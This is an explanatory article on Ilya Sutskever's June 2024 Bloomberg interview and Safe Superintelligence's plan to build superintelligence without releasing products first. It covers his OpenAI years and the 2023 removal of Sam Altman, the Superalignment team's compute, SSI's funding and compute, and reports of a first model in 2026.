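# Ilya Sutskever's June 2024 Bloomberg interview and Safe Superintelligence's "straight shot" plan

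## The interview and Sutskever's years at OpenAI

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is an American artificial intelligence company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced the company on X on 19 June 2024. The same day, Bloomberg published an interview in which he explained the plan to the journalist Ashlee Vance. SSI's only aim is to build a safe superintelligence. Its founders intend to do this without selling lesser systems first, an approach they call a "straight shot".

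Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the goal OpenAI set itself, means less advanced AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Reporters often conflate the two. For example, the Associated Press's *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* describes AGI as "better-than-human AI". To make either kind of system safe, developers would have to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims they intend.

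SSI plans to sell no interim products. Sutskever told Vance that "its first product will be the safe superintelligence", in a passage that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes in *OpenAI Original*. This business model should shield the research from commercial pressure and keep the company out of what Sutskever called a "competitive rat race". The founders also want to engineer safety into the system itself. Sutskever described this as "safe like nuclear safety" and contrasted it with "trust and safety", the internet industry's term for moderating content and preventing abuse of a product.

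Sutskever trained under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. In 2012 he, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that many in the field treat as the start of modern AI. He then worked at Google. His SSI co-founder Daniel Gross had led AI work at Apple, been a partner at the startup accelerator Y Combinator and backed several AI companies, including Keen Technologies, which is also trying to build AGI. Gross left SSI for Meta in 2025. Daniel Levy, the third founder, had spent the previous two years at OpenAI, as CNN reported in *He tried to oust OpenAI's CEO. Now, he's starting a 'safe' rival*.

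### From non-profit to Microsoft partner

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research organisation that promised to put "a good outcome for all" ahead of its own interest. Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave it $38 million. He and the other founders later decided they needed a for-profit entity to attract top researchers and raise large sums, as OPB reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk wanted to control that entity, but the others refused, and he left the board in 2018.

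Sam Altman, who became chief executive, then set up a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn returns up to a limit, while the non-profit's board kept control. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and $13 billion in total from 2019 on, according to California Insider. OpenAI needed the money mostly for compute, the computing power that a lab uses to train, study and run AI systems. Altman explained that OpenAI turned commercial because it had "to pay the bills", as Hetzner noted in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (2024). In October 2025 OpenAI restructured again as a public benefit corporation, in which the non-profit holds 26% and Microsoft 27%.

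Sutskever's testimony in Musk v. Altman suggests that he did not object to all this. Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying its non-profit mission. In May 2026, Sutskever told the court that nobody had ever promised that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, and that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", as Wang reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He also explained why the mission needed more funding, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU reported in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

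### The Superalignment team and its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to solve within four years the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. Shapira noted in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that Sutskever would make this his main work. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over those four years.

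The pledge fixed an amount of compute as of July 2023, but OpenAI never told the team how it would spread that compute over time. One person familiar with the work told Jeremy Kahn, for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), that the pledge could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. If the last was true, OpenAI might have been on schedule when it closed the team. But that is hard to believe, because half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never got anything close to the promised amount, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra processors between the quarterly budgets.

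Four people who had worked on or with the team told *The New Yorker* that its actual share was between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to an April 2026 article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of it was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI's total compute was growing, so that percentage may use a different base from the pledge and doesn't directly show what fraction of the promised compute the team received. OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable work. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him the commitment had never been realistic.

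The team published one notable paper, in December 2023, on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after the boardroom crisis of November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough standing inside OpenAI to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

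### The removal of Sam Altman

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before he acted. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, also for Musk's lawsuit, he said the idea had not been feasible until several directors left in quick succession, because too much of the board had been friendly with Altman. In 2023 he took his complaints to the three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and they asked him for evidence.

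He gave them a 52-page document. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. CTech reported in *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* that he sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak. *The New Yorker* instead describes about seventy pages of internal messages, about both Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Sutskever wrote a separate memo on Brockman, which may account for the difference.

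On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors voted Altman out. They said publicly only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Sutskever personally told Altman the news, and Brockman resigned. Sutskever had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way", but hundreds of them threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered to take in Altman and anyone who followed him. That weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI employees, that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it.

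By 20 November Sutskever had changed sides. He wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", and threatened to leave unless the board resigned, as Hetzner and Ivanova reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023). Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Sutskever gave up his board seat and, according to Kahn, never returned to work, although he remained formally employed for another six months.

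Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024 and later said that it was his own choice. Leike resigned within days. He wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then disbanded the Superalignment team, which had about 25 people by then, and moved its members to other groups. OpenAI said that spreading them through the company would serve its safety goals better.

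### Why Sutskever acted

Outsiders suggested a motive for Sutskever before he gave one. Fortune (2023) reported that within days of Altman's dismissal, Musk was publicly asking what had scared Sutskever so badly. The journalist Kara Swisher reported that Sutskever thought Altman was pushing the technology "too far, too fast". Hinton told Bloomberg in June 2024 that people like Sutskever wanted significant resources for safety and that people interested in profits, like Altman, did not. By the time SSI launched, some reporters were treating safety concerns as the established motive. CTech's *Why AI innovator Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to prioritize safety* gives underinvestment in safety as the reason for the attempt to oust Altman.

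The evidence that has since come out is mostly about honesty. In court, Sutskever confirmed the charges that Altman lied and set executives against each other. Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause", and listed Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). Farrow and Marantz found no single damning item in the memos, but describe an accumulation of smaller matters in which Altman offers two people the same job, tells conflicting stories about who should appear on a livestream, and misleads people about safety requirements. Safety does come up in Sutskever's document, in an episode about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval from an internal safety board, but the charge is that Altman misreported a colleague's opinion on this.

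Sutskever told the court that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive" to ambitious aims such as building safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His argument, then, was that a lab whose chief executive deceives his colleagues is a bad place to build something dangerous. Leike publicly made a different complaint, that Altman put commercial interests first, shipping products too fast and giving safety researchers too few resources. The Superalignment team's compute supports that complaint. Sutskever may well have shared it, but he does not give it as his reason for removing Altman in the public parts of his memo and testimony.

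His case also had a weakness that he now concedes. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he did not check her accounts with the other people he named. Doing so "didn't occur to me", he said in the deposition. He called the removal "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

Sutskever told Vance almost none of this in June 2024. Asked about his relationship with Altman, he said "it's good" and that Altman knew about the new company "in broad strokes". He described the months since the crisis only as "very strange", twice, and doubted he could give a much better answer.

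### A second OpenAI

Vance wrote that SSI was "in some ways a throwback to the original OpenAI concept". OpenAI had started as a research organisation that would build AGI, but the cost of compute pushed it towards Microsoft and products. Siegler called the new company "OpenAI Original", after Coca-Cola Classic, the drink Coca-Cola brought back when New Coke flopped. CTech also saw SSI as a second attempt at a corporate structure for safe AI, and thought its success would depend on whether Sutskever had learned from the first.

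The comparison with OpenAI holds for products but not for ownership. OpenAI started as a non-profit funded by donations, while SSI started as a company with investors, whom Sutskever would not name to Vance, and it intends to sell a superintelligence one day. Hetzner noted at the launch that the founders had not said whether they would cap investors' returns, as OpenAI once did. Given what Sutskever later told the court about missions and structures, he may not think the non-profit form is the part of OpenAI worth recovering.

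The lessons Sutskever has stated are narrower than those others have drawn for him. In the launch statement, the founders promise freedom from "management overhead or product cycles" and from short-term commercial pressures. They do not mention OpenAI, though a reader who knew the history would almost certainly notice the allusion. Under oath, Sutskever said he left OpenAI to pursue "a big new vision", which he thought would suit a new company better. He said SSI's purpose was "a new and different kind of research". From the crisis itself, he says he learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He was also bleak about who will end up in charge of AGI, saying it will most likely be someone skilled in the use of power and that choosing that person will be much like choosing between politicians. Vance, Siegler and CTech inferred from the way SSI was set up that commerce had ruined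 OpenAI, which is a reasonable inference, but Sutskever does not say so in any of these statements.

### Doubts about his candour and resolve

In his farewell post of 14 May, Sutskever wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman and his colleagues. He described his next project only as "very personally meaningful". Five weeks later he launched SSI, a rival to OpenAI. Commenters on an AI risk forum asked why anyone should believe SSI's stated principles in June if he had been less than candid in May. Siegler thought the announcement of Sutskever's departure was deliberately worded to suggest that he might leave AI altogether.

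The memo makes the May post look worse than those critics could have known. Six months before declaring confidence in Altman's leadership, Sutskever had concluded that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". He has since repeated the point in court.

There are kinder explanations. The post was about AGI and SSI's goal is superintelligence, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other, although that distinction will reassure few readers. Farewell messages are also polite by convention. Money may have mattered too, because OpenAI was then making departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Kahn described those terms but did not report whether Sutskever had signed such an agreement. Sutskever had a great deal to lose either way. He valued his OpenAI stake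 at about $5 billion in November 2025 and $7 billion in May 2026, so the head of SSI also has a fortune that depends on a competitor's value.

Some also doubt Sutskever's nerve. He had considered the dismissal for a year but abandoned it after three days. According to one account of that week, excerpted on Slashdot, his "resolve immediately started to crack" and he began pleading with the other directors to reconsider. Some Slashdot commenters concluded that he lacked the courage to run a project as dangerous as SSI's. Others did not want any one person to decide whether a superintelligence was safe, and asked for independent experts to review the plan before he built anything. His nerve matters to the straight shot plan because he would have to turn down revenue for years while his staff and investors watched other labs earn it.

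Sutskever's defence is that he changed sides to protect OpenAI. He told the court that he had expected it to "be destroyed" otherwise, as CTech reported in *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. He called the attempt to remove Altman a "Hail Mary", a long shot. During the crisis, Toner had told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever said in his deposition that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no. How far this excuses him depends on how dangerous it was to leave Altman in charge. Saving the company was sensible if the trouble was bad management, but saving it with Altman as its head is much harder to justify if his dishonesty put safe AGI out of reach, as the memo implies.

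Some observers still counted the episode in his favour. CTech saw it as a reason to believe him about SSI, since he had risked his position to challenge Altman and then given up a secure job to start again. He had done something similar in 2015, when he turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. One commenter on the forum did not expect the plan to work, but thought his record fairly honourable and said it would be lovely to see him spend a great deal of venture capital on alignment.

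## Building superintelligence with no products on the way

Sutskever told Vance that SSI's first product would be the safe superintelligence and that the company "will not do anything else up until then", as quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. Taken literally, that rules out a rival to ChatGPT, paid access for software developers, consulting work and anything else a lab might sell to cover its costs. He said little about what the superintelligence would do, except that it should do more than converse well and should help people with more ambitious tasks.

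He gave no date either. Gross came closest three months later, when he said SSI wanted investors who would let it spend "a couple of years doing R&D" before bringing its product to market, as Business Day (2024) reported.

### The argument for selling nothing

Sutskever has never set out the whole argument in one place, but it can be pieced together from his statements. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that a lab that sells a product needs a large staff of engineers and salespeople, and that its researchers spend much of their time on features for customers. The lab also has to respond when a rival releases something better or cheaper, which forces it into what Sutskever called "difficult trade-offs". He gave no examples, but one would presumably be cutting short a safety test to match a competitor's launch. A lab with no product has no customers to lose, so it can "come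 out only when we are ready, and not before".

In their launch statement, the founders of Safe Superintelligence also promised to improve their AI's capabilities as quickly as they could, provided that safety "always remains ahead", which they said would let them "scale in peace". To keep that promise, a lab must be able to stop, perhaps for many months, when its capabilities get ahead of its safety work. A company with paying customers would find that very hard.

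But the argument is incomplete, because having no customers frees SSI only from competition over products, not from competition to build superintelligence first. If other labs are pursuing the same goal, any pause by SSI gives them time to overtake it. Founders who believe their rivals are less careful will see that as a reason to hurry.

In September 2024 Sutskever said SSI had identified "a mountain that's a bit different" from his earlier work, and that "the paradigm will change" once someone reaches the top, according to Reuters' *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup*. He said the most important safety work on superintelligence would take place at that point. He did not say what the new paradigm would be, and his only hint was about scaling, the practice of improving AI by training bigger models with more data and compute. He said that everyone talks about scaling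 but nobody asks what they are scaling, and that the formula that worked for the past decade will change.

If he is right, a lab gives up less than it seems to by having no products, because much of what OpenAI and others learn about safety from their chatbots would apply to a kind of system that is about to become obsolete. But it is hard to see how safety can always remain ahead of capabilities, as the launch statement says it will, if the most important safety work starts only after the capabilities arrive. Perhaps Sutskever meant that SSI would stop once those capabilities arrived and do the safety work before going any further. He did not say so, and that plan would make SSI's freedom to pause even more important.

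### Would SSI release human-level AI first?

Reuters asked Sutskever whether SSI would release AI as smart as humans before it had superintelligence. The June commitment ruled this out, but Sutskever replied that the question was whether such a system would be safe and "a force for good in the world". He said he could not offer a definitive plan because he expected the world to change so much by then, and that the decision might not be SSI's alone.

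His answer loosened the commitment, even though he repeated in the same interview that SSI's first product would be the safe superintelligence. It replaced a firm rule with a judgement that SSI would make later, based on safety and benefit. Labs that sell AI products say they make the same judgement before each launch. But the question was about a system that nobody had in 2024, so his answer did not justify releasing an ordinary chatbot in the meantime.

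### Can a small latecomer get there?

Many early critics thought the plan was not feasible. TechRadar's *OpenAI co-founder's new company promises 'Safe Superintelligence'* called the plan "a laughably impossible dream" and the company's name an oxymoron. Hetzner noted that the founders had not explained how they would pay their bills while building such a system.

A commenter on the AI risk forum could not see how the plan made sense, because SSI would have to reach superintelligence before DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and do more safety work on the way, with fewer resources, a smaller team and a later start. The blogger Michael Tsai wrote in *Safe Superintelligence Inc* (2024) that he did not understand how SSI would know whether its work was safe, and wished it "good luck" in beating companies less focused on safety. SSI had ten employees in September 2024, and Globes' *SSI could be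 set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported just over 50 by August 2026.

Sutskever's reply assumes that a new paradigm will replace the methods everyone uses now, so a long lead in those methods would not be worth much. He told Patel that what other labs are doing "will go some distance and then peter out", and that the rush to scale had left the industry with more companies than ideas. He thinks today's models lack reliable generalisation, the ability to apply what they have learned to new situations. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt, while a model needs far more data and supervision to learn a skill. He has ideas about how to close that gap but would not discuss them, because AI companies no longer talk freely about such things. He also maintains that SSI has enough compute to test them.

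Outsiders cannot check any of this, and his forecast about the other labs has not come true so far. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman called it a "generational leap" (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026). Sutskever could answer that current methods can still produce some gains. He told Patel that the other labs would keep improving their models and could earn "stupendous" revenue even after they stalled. His forecast is hard to disprove because it allows for so much success.

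His stated goals for SSI have also been more modest than the critics assumed. In 2024 he told Reuters that he had a very high opinion of the industry and claimed only that SSI could "make a contribution". A year later he described the company to Patel as "an attempt to be a voice and a participant", and said he expected several superintelligences to appear at roughly the same time. A participant does not have to be first, but it does have to be near the front when superintelligence arrives, or the others will have little reason to listen to it.

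Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, joked that SSI was bound to succeed because "superintelligence that is never achieved is guaranteed to be safe", as quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI is Not Open, will Safe Superintelligence be Safe?* Customers and independent testers can tell roughly how good a lab's products are, but when a lab has none, outsiders can't tell whether it is close to a breakthrough or getting nowhere, and this can go on for a long time. DeepMind, probably the nearest precedent, started in 2010 and took about ten years to produce its first system of major practical use, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. By then Google had owned it for six years. SSI's silence so far is therefore only weak evidence of failure, though it isn't evidence of success.

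### What a lab learns by releasing its systems

Other labs defend their products partly on safety grounds. They release successively stronger systems, a practice called iterative deployment, so that developers and society can learn from each one. Patel argued for this approach, telling Sutskever that he could not think of any other engineering field in which people had made something safe mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aeroplanes crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are much harder to find, because people used both, noticed failures and corrected them. Patel also argued that a malevolent AI is only one danger. Nobody knows what people will do with a superintelligence, and gradual access would spread out its impact and give people time to prepare.

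His examples come from fields in which people survived the failures and could learn from them. Engineers can study the wreckage of an aeroplane and fix the next one, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to fix anything. That makes practice on weaker systems more valuable, unless we can learn little from them about stronger ones. So the case for the straight shot depends heavily on Sutskever's premise that superintelligence will be a very different kind of AI from today's. Even if it is, SSI will presumably build weaker versions of the new kind first and can test them privately. Private tests would not address most of Patel's second point, because a few dozen employees cannot find out how millions of strangers will use a system.

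### Does staying out of the market slow the race?

Another commenter on the forum defended the plan on different grounds. They argued that a lab that sells nothing adds less to race dynamics, the pressure on competing labs to move faster and take less care than they would alone. They wished all the other labs had the same policy, and mentioned that a notification about Anthropic's new model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had appeared as they typed. They also thought that having no products would let SSI's researchers work on the safety problems of superintelligence instead of shallow control of what chatbots write.

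Sutskever later gave Patel an account of competition that supports this. In the past, he said, one company has produced an advance and another has scrambled to produce something similar. Even if a new system's makers keep their method secret, other labs learn from its release "that something different is possible, and that is information". SSI gives its rivals no such information while it releases nothing. But the straight shot only postpones the problem, because releasing a working superintelligence would show every other lab that it can be done, at the point when haste would be most dangerous.

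Someone replied on the forum that SSI's secrecy might also make other labs paranoid that it was ahead of them, though they thought the original point was probably stronger. SSI has given its rivals little evidence of its progress. In 2024 Sutskever told Reuters that he hoped to open-source some of its safety work, but the company published no research in its first two years, as the Chinese AI news site 机器之心 noted in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). Siegler saw SSI as one more competitor in a crowded field. He thought the new AI companies would all push one another, and asked "towards what, exactly?" There is no public sign that any lab has sped up because of SSI, so the commenter was probably right that the original point is stronger. That could change quickly if SSI's rivals came to believe that it had made a breakthrough.

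### Sutskever's partial change of mind

By November 2025 Sutskever had accepted part of the case for iterative deployment. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, he answered "Maybe". He still saw a lot of merit in staying out of daily market competition, but he gave two reasons why SSI might change the plan.

One reason for changing the plan, a practical one, was that superintelligence might take a long time. Later in the interview, Sutskever guessed that an AI able to learn as well as a person, and to become superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away, much longer than Gross's couple of years. By that estimate, this reason may well apply already.

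His other reason was that the public needs to see powerful AI. People can read an essay about what AI will do and find it interesting, he said, but watching an AI do it is "incomparable". He compared imagining future AI to talking about being old and frail while still young. In his view, most people who work on AI can't imagine it either, so "you've got to be showing the thing". He said that over the past year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, but said only that this change "may" feed back into SSI's plans.

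Sutskever had safety in mind as well as public education. He predicted that as AI becomes visibly more powerful, fierce competitors will begin to collaborate on safety, governments and the public will want to act, and AI companies will become "much more paranoid" about their own systems. He thinks the companies are relaxed now because today's AI makes mistakes and so does not feel powerful. If he is right, a lab that hides its strongest system delays the caution that the system would inspire in everyone else, which is a serious argument against his original plan.

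He also said that any plan, even a straight shot, would include a gradual release, and that the only question was "the first thing that you get out of the door". To explain what that might be, he questioned the usual picture of AGI as a system that already knows how to do every job. People start with a foundation of skills and rely on continual learning after they start work. Sutskever imagined a superintelligence as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who does not know very much yet. Its makers would send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn the job by trial and error. Patel summed this up as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that can already do them all, and Sutskever agreed.

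A system that still has to learn how to do its work would be much less capable at release than the word "superintelligence" suggests. SSI could release it early, let it improve in use and still say it had kept its June 2024 commitment to make safe superintelligence its first product. That could look a lot like iterative deployment, except that one system would improve over time, whereas other labs release a series of models. SSI would also learn from real-world failures, as Patel wanted.

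The release might not stay gradual for long. Patel pointed out that copies of the system could learn thousands of different jobs at the same time and then pool what they had learned, which people cannot do. The combined system might then be superintelligent in effect, even if it never improved its own software. Sutskever expected such a system to bring rapid economic growth, though he thought regulation might slow it. He found the speed hard to predict because the world is large and parts of it move slowly. He did not explain how SSI would control the pace once the copies were at work, and without that control only the start of the release would be gradual.

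### The reports of a first model in August 2026

Nine months later, several people suggested that SSI was about to release something. Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management has invested in SSI, made the most specific claim. In early August 2026 he said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On 26 August the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that he expected the release by early the following week.

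Around 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in SSI, wrote that he had just got access to a new model, which he did not name, and that its release would be the most important of the year. Andrew Curran, who comments on AI news, then passed on a rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, but said he could not verify it. 机器之心 thought these clues pointed to SSI.

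Globes added some technical detail, citing unnamed experts. When people give a current model a document, the model holds the text in a temporary window and loses it when the conversation ends. SSI had apparently found a way to update the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, while the model reads. That would fit the eager student Sutskever had described to Patel, but anyone who had heard that interview could have guessed it.

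SSI confirmed none of this, and Sutskever did not comment. Of the people named in the reports, only Baker reportedly mentioned SSI, and he has a financial interest in it. Casado may have been talking about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about nine days after his post. If Baker was right about SSI's intentions, the company was ready to make a language model its first product. It would then have had to persuade people that the model was an early form of superintelligence, or admit it had dropped its June 2024 commitment. SSI launched nothing in August and does not appear to have released any model by early December 2026.

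## Money, computing power and insulation from commercial pressure

SSI has never had revenue, so investors pay for everything it does. Sutskever still told Vance, in the passage Siegler quotes, that the company would be "fully insulated from the outside pressures" of products and competition. In the launch statement, which appears in Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* (2024), the founders promise insulation only from "short-term commercial pressures" and say that their "team, investors, and business model are all aligned" with the goal.

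SSI could avoid customers and product cycles by selling nothing. It was harder to judge whether its investors shared its goal, because in June 2024 Sutskever would not say who they were or how much they had put in. The founders also did not explain the company's legal form or its investors' rights. Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research, thought SSI's choice of investors would reveal more than its "lofty mission statement".

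### Customers and owners

Gross told Vance that raising capital would not be one of the company's problems, and he was right about the first few billion dollars. Vance had pointed to a longer-term difficulty: every leading lab needs more and more compute as its models grow. A lab that sells nothing can only pay for that compute by going back to investors.

CTech concluded that the plan needs investors who will wait a long time for a return that may never come, and who treat their money more as philanthropy than as investment. OpenAI was initially funded by philanthropists, but they could not give it enough money.

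SSI has no customers to satisfy, but it still has owners. Customers press a company every day by complaining or leaving for a rival. Owners step in less often but have more power, since they usually elect the directors, vote on a sale and decide whether to put in more money. Venture capital funds also normally have to pay back their own investors within about ten years, and Sutskever thinks the AI he wants to build could take twenty. If SSI's owners lost patience, it would have no sales to fall back on, so in that respect it depends on them more than a lab with paying customers does.

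### The first $3 billion

In September 2024 SSI announced that it had raised $1 billion, and sources put its valuation at $5 billion. The investors were the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global and SV Angel, along with NFDG, a partnership that Gross ran with Nat Friedman. Business Day reported that SSI had a regular for-profit structure, which partly settled the question of its legal form. SSI had not announced anything like the non-profit board that dismissed Altman.

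SSI raised its money in cash, whereas AI startups often accept part of their funding as credit to spend with one cloud company. Cash left SSI free to choose its suppliers, though Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024) warned that $1 billion might not last long without revenue. Axios also noted that many of the investors had stakes in OpenAI. Those investors may be more patient, because a firm that already profits from ChatGPT's success can afford to keep SSI as a long shot, but they still expect a return.

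By February 2025 SSI was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation above $30 billion, and the San Francisco firm Greenoaks planned to contribute $500 million, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*. SSI ultimately raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, Globes reported in *Ilya Sustkever's SSI declines Meta acquisition offer*. Its valuation had risen more than sixfold in about seven months. Investors who bought in at that price will profit only if SSI becomes worth much more than $32 billion, which seems hard to do without eventually selling something very valuable.

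The 2025 round also brought in companies that sell computing power. In April, Google's cloud business agreed to sell SSI access to its tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google had once kept for itself. The same week, a source told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the chipmaker Nvidia had both invested in SSI (*Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*). None of the three companies would comment, and Reuters could not establish the terms. AI suppliers now commonly invest in labs that then buy their chips or cloud services. But Alphabet also owns DeepMind, so less than a year after its launch SSI depended on a rival's parent company for both money and chips.

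### Meta's bid and Gross's departure

While SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation, Meta offered to buy it. Sutskever told Patel, "I said no." CNBC's sources, quoted by OODA Loop, said Meta also tried and failed to hire him. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then began negotiating with Gross. Fortune (2025) confirmed that Meta hired both Gross and Friedman for its own superintelligence effort, and CNBC's sources said it would also get a stake in NFDG. Because NFDG had invested in SSI, Meta may have gained a small indirect interest in SSI, depending on which of NFDG's holdings the deal covered.

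As SSI's chief executive, Gross was responsible for raising money and securing compute. After he left for Meta, Sutskever became chief executive in July 2025 and Levy became president. Patel told Sutskever that people had wondered why a founder would leave a company that was making breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that Gross "in some sense said yes" to Meta's offer and got "a lot of near-term liquidity" by leaving, and that nobody else from SSI joined Meta.

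His explanation is plausible, but it implies that SSI was not fully insulated from commercial pressure. SSI had no customers, but a richer company wanted to buy its shares and hire its founders, and one of the three founders accepted. Still, Sutskever's refusal is the best evidence so far that he means what he says about the plan. He turned down what would presumably have been an enormous payout for himself and a quick return for his investors, even though SSI had no product or revenue to fall back on.

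### Does SSI have enough compute for research?

Patel doubted that a company of SSI's size could tell a good idea from a bad one without the compute other labs have. In November 2025 he cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total.

Sutskever answered that total budgets are misleading. SSI had raised $3 billion and its rivals far more, but much of their compute goes to inference (running finished models for customers). What remains for research "becomes fragmented" among many projects and types of model. He added that new ideas have not needed the largest computers of their day. AlexNet used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64.

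His claim about inference can be checked against estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources AI companies use. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. For Anthropic in 2025, the estimates are $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split about evenly between the two uses. These figures rest partly on leaked documents and projections, but they suggest that inference took between a quarter and a half of the leading labs' compute, and that its share was growing at OpenAI.

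If SSI spent all of its $3 billion on compute over three years, it would spend an average of $1 billion a year. That is a generous estimate, because SSI also has salaries to pay. According to Epoch AI, Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount, which puts its 2025 total at about $17 billion. A projection that Epoch AI cites puts OpenAI's research and training compute alone at about $9 billion for 2025. Leaving out inference therefore cuts the ratio of OpenAI's spending to SSI's from about 17 to 1 to about 9 to 1. Sutskever is right that the gap is smaller than it looks, but it is still very large.

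The rest of the difference would have to come from OpenAI splitting its research compute among projects. It would need to divide that compute equally among nine projects before each got as little as SSI's one. That is quite possible. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went on the final training runs of models it released, with the rest going on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Sutskever also knows from experience how little compute one team at a big lab can get. If the Superalignment team had received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's 2024 compute, its share would have been worth roughly $70 million to $140 million a year, far less than he can spend at SSI.

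So SSI probably can test a few unusual ideas as thoroughly as a team inside OpenAI could. But OpenAI can then move a large share of its compute to an idea that works, and SSI could not match that in 2025. Sutskever more or less accepted this when he told Patel that more compute helps a lab that wants to build "the absolutely best system", especially when everyone uses the same methods. His argument is about the resources needed to find a new method, and SSI would still need the resources to build a superintelligence with it.

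### Nvidia and the cost of scaling up

SSI reached that more expensive stage in July 2026. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," the company posted on X, as quoted in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia had agreed to make a "substantial" investment in SSI and give it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform. SSI expected this to increase its compute tenfold within twelve months.

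The companies did not disclose the sum, but people familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that Nvidia had committed $5 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：英伟达将向Ilya Sutskever的AI研究实验室投资50亿美元*. At the 2025 valuation, that would buy about 14% of SSI, but nobody has published the valuation at which Nvidia invested. In their joint announcement, NVIDIA (2026) and SSI said that Nvidia had invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's research. An informed buyer's investment is better evidence of progress than SSI's own statements, but it isn't independent evidence, because Nvidia gains from the deal even if the research fails. Globes thought SSI would probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* adds that SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips, so Nvidia also took a customer from a rival.

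Nvidia may suit a lab with no products fairly well as an owner, because it earns money when SSI buys chips, whether or not SSI sells anything. But it also has strong reason to want SSI to use more compute, and might be less pleased if SSI stopped for many months to let its safety work catch up. The closest thing to commercial work that SSI has announced is its collaboration with Nvidia on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms, which will use SSI's "unique insights".

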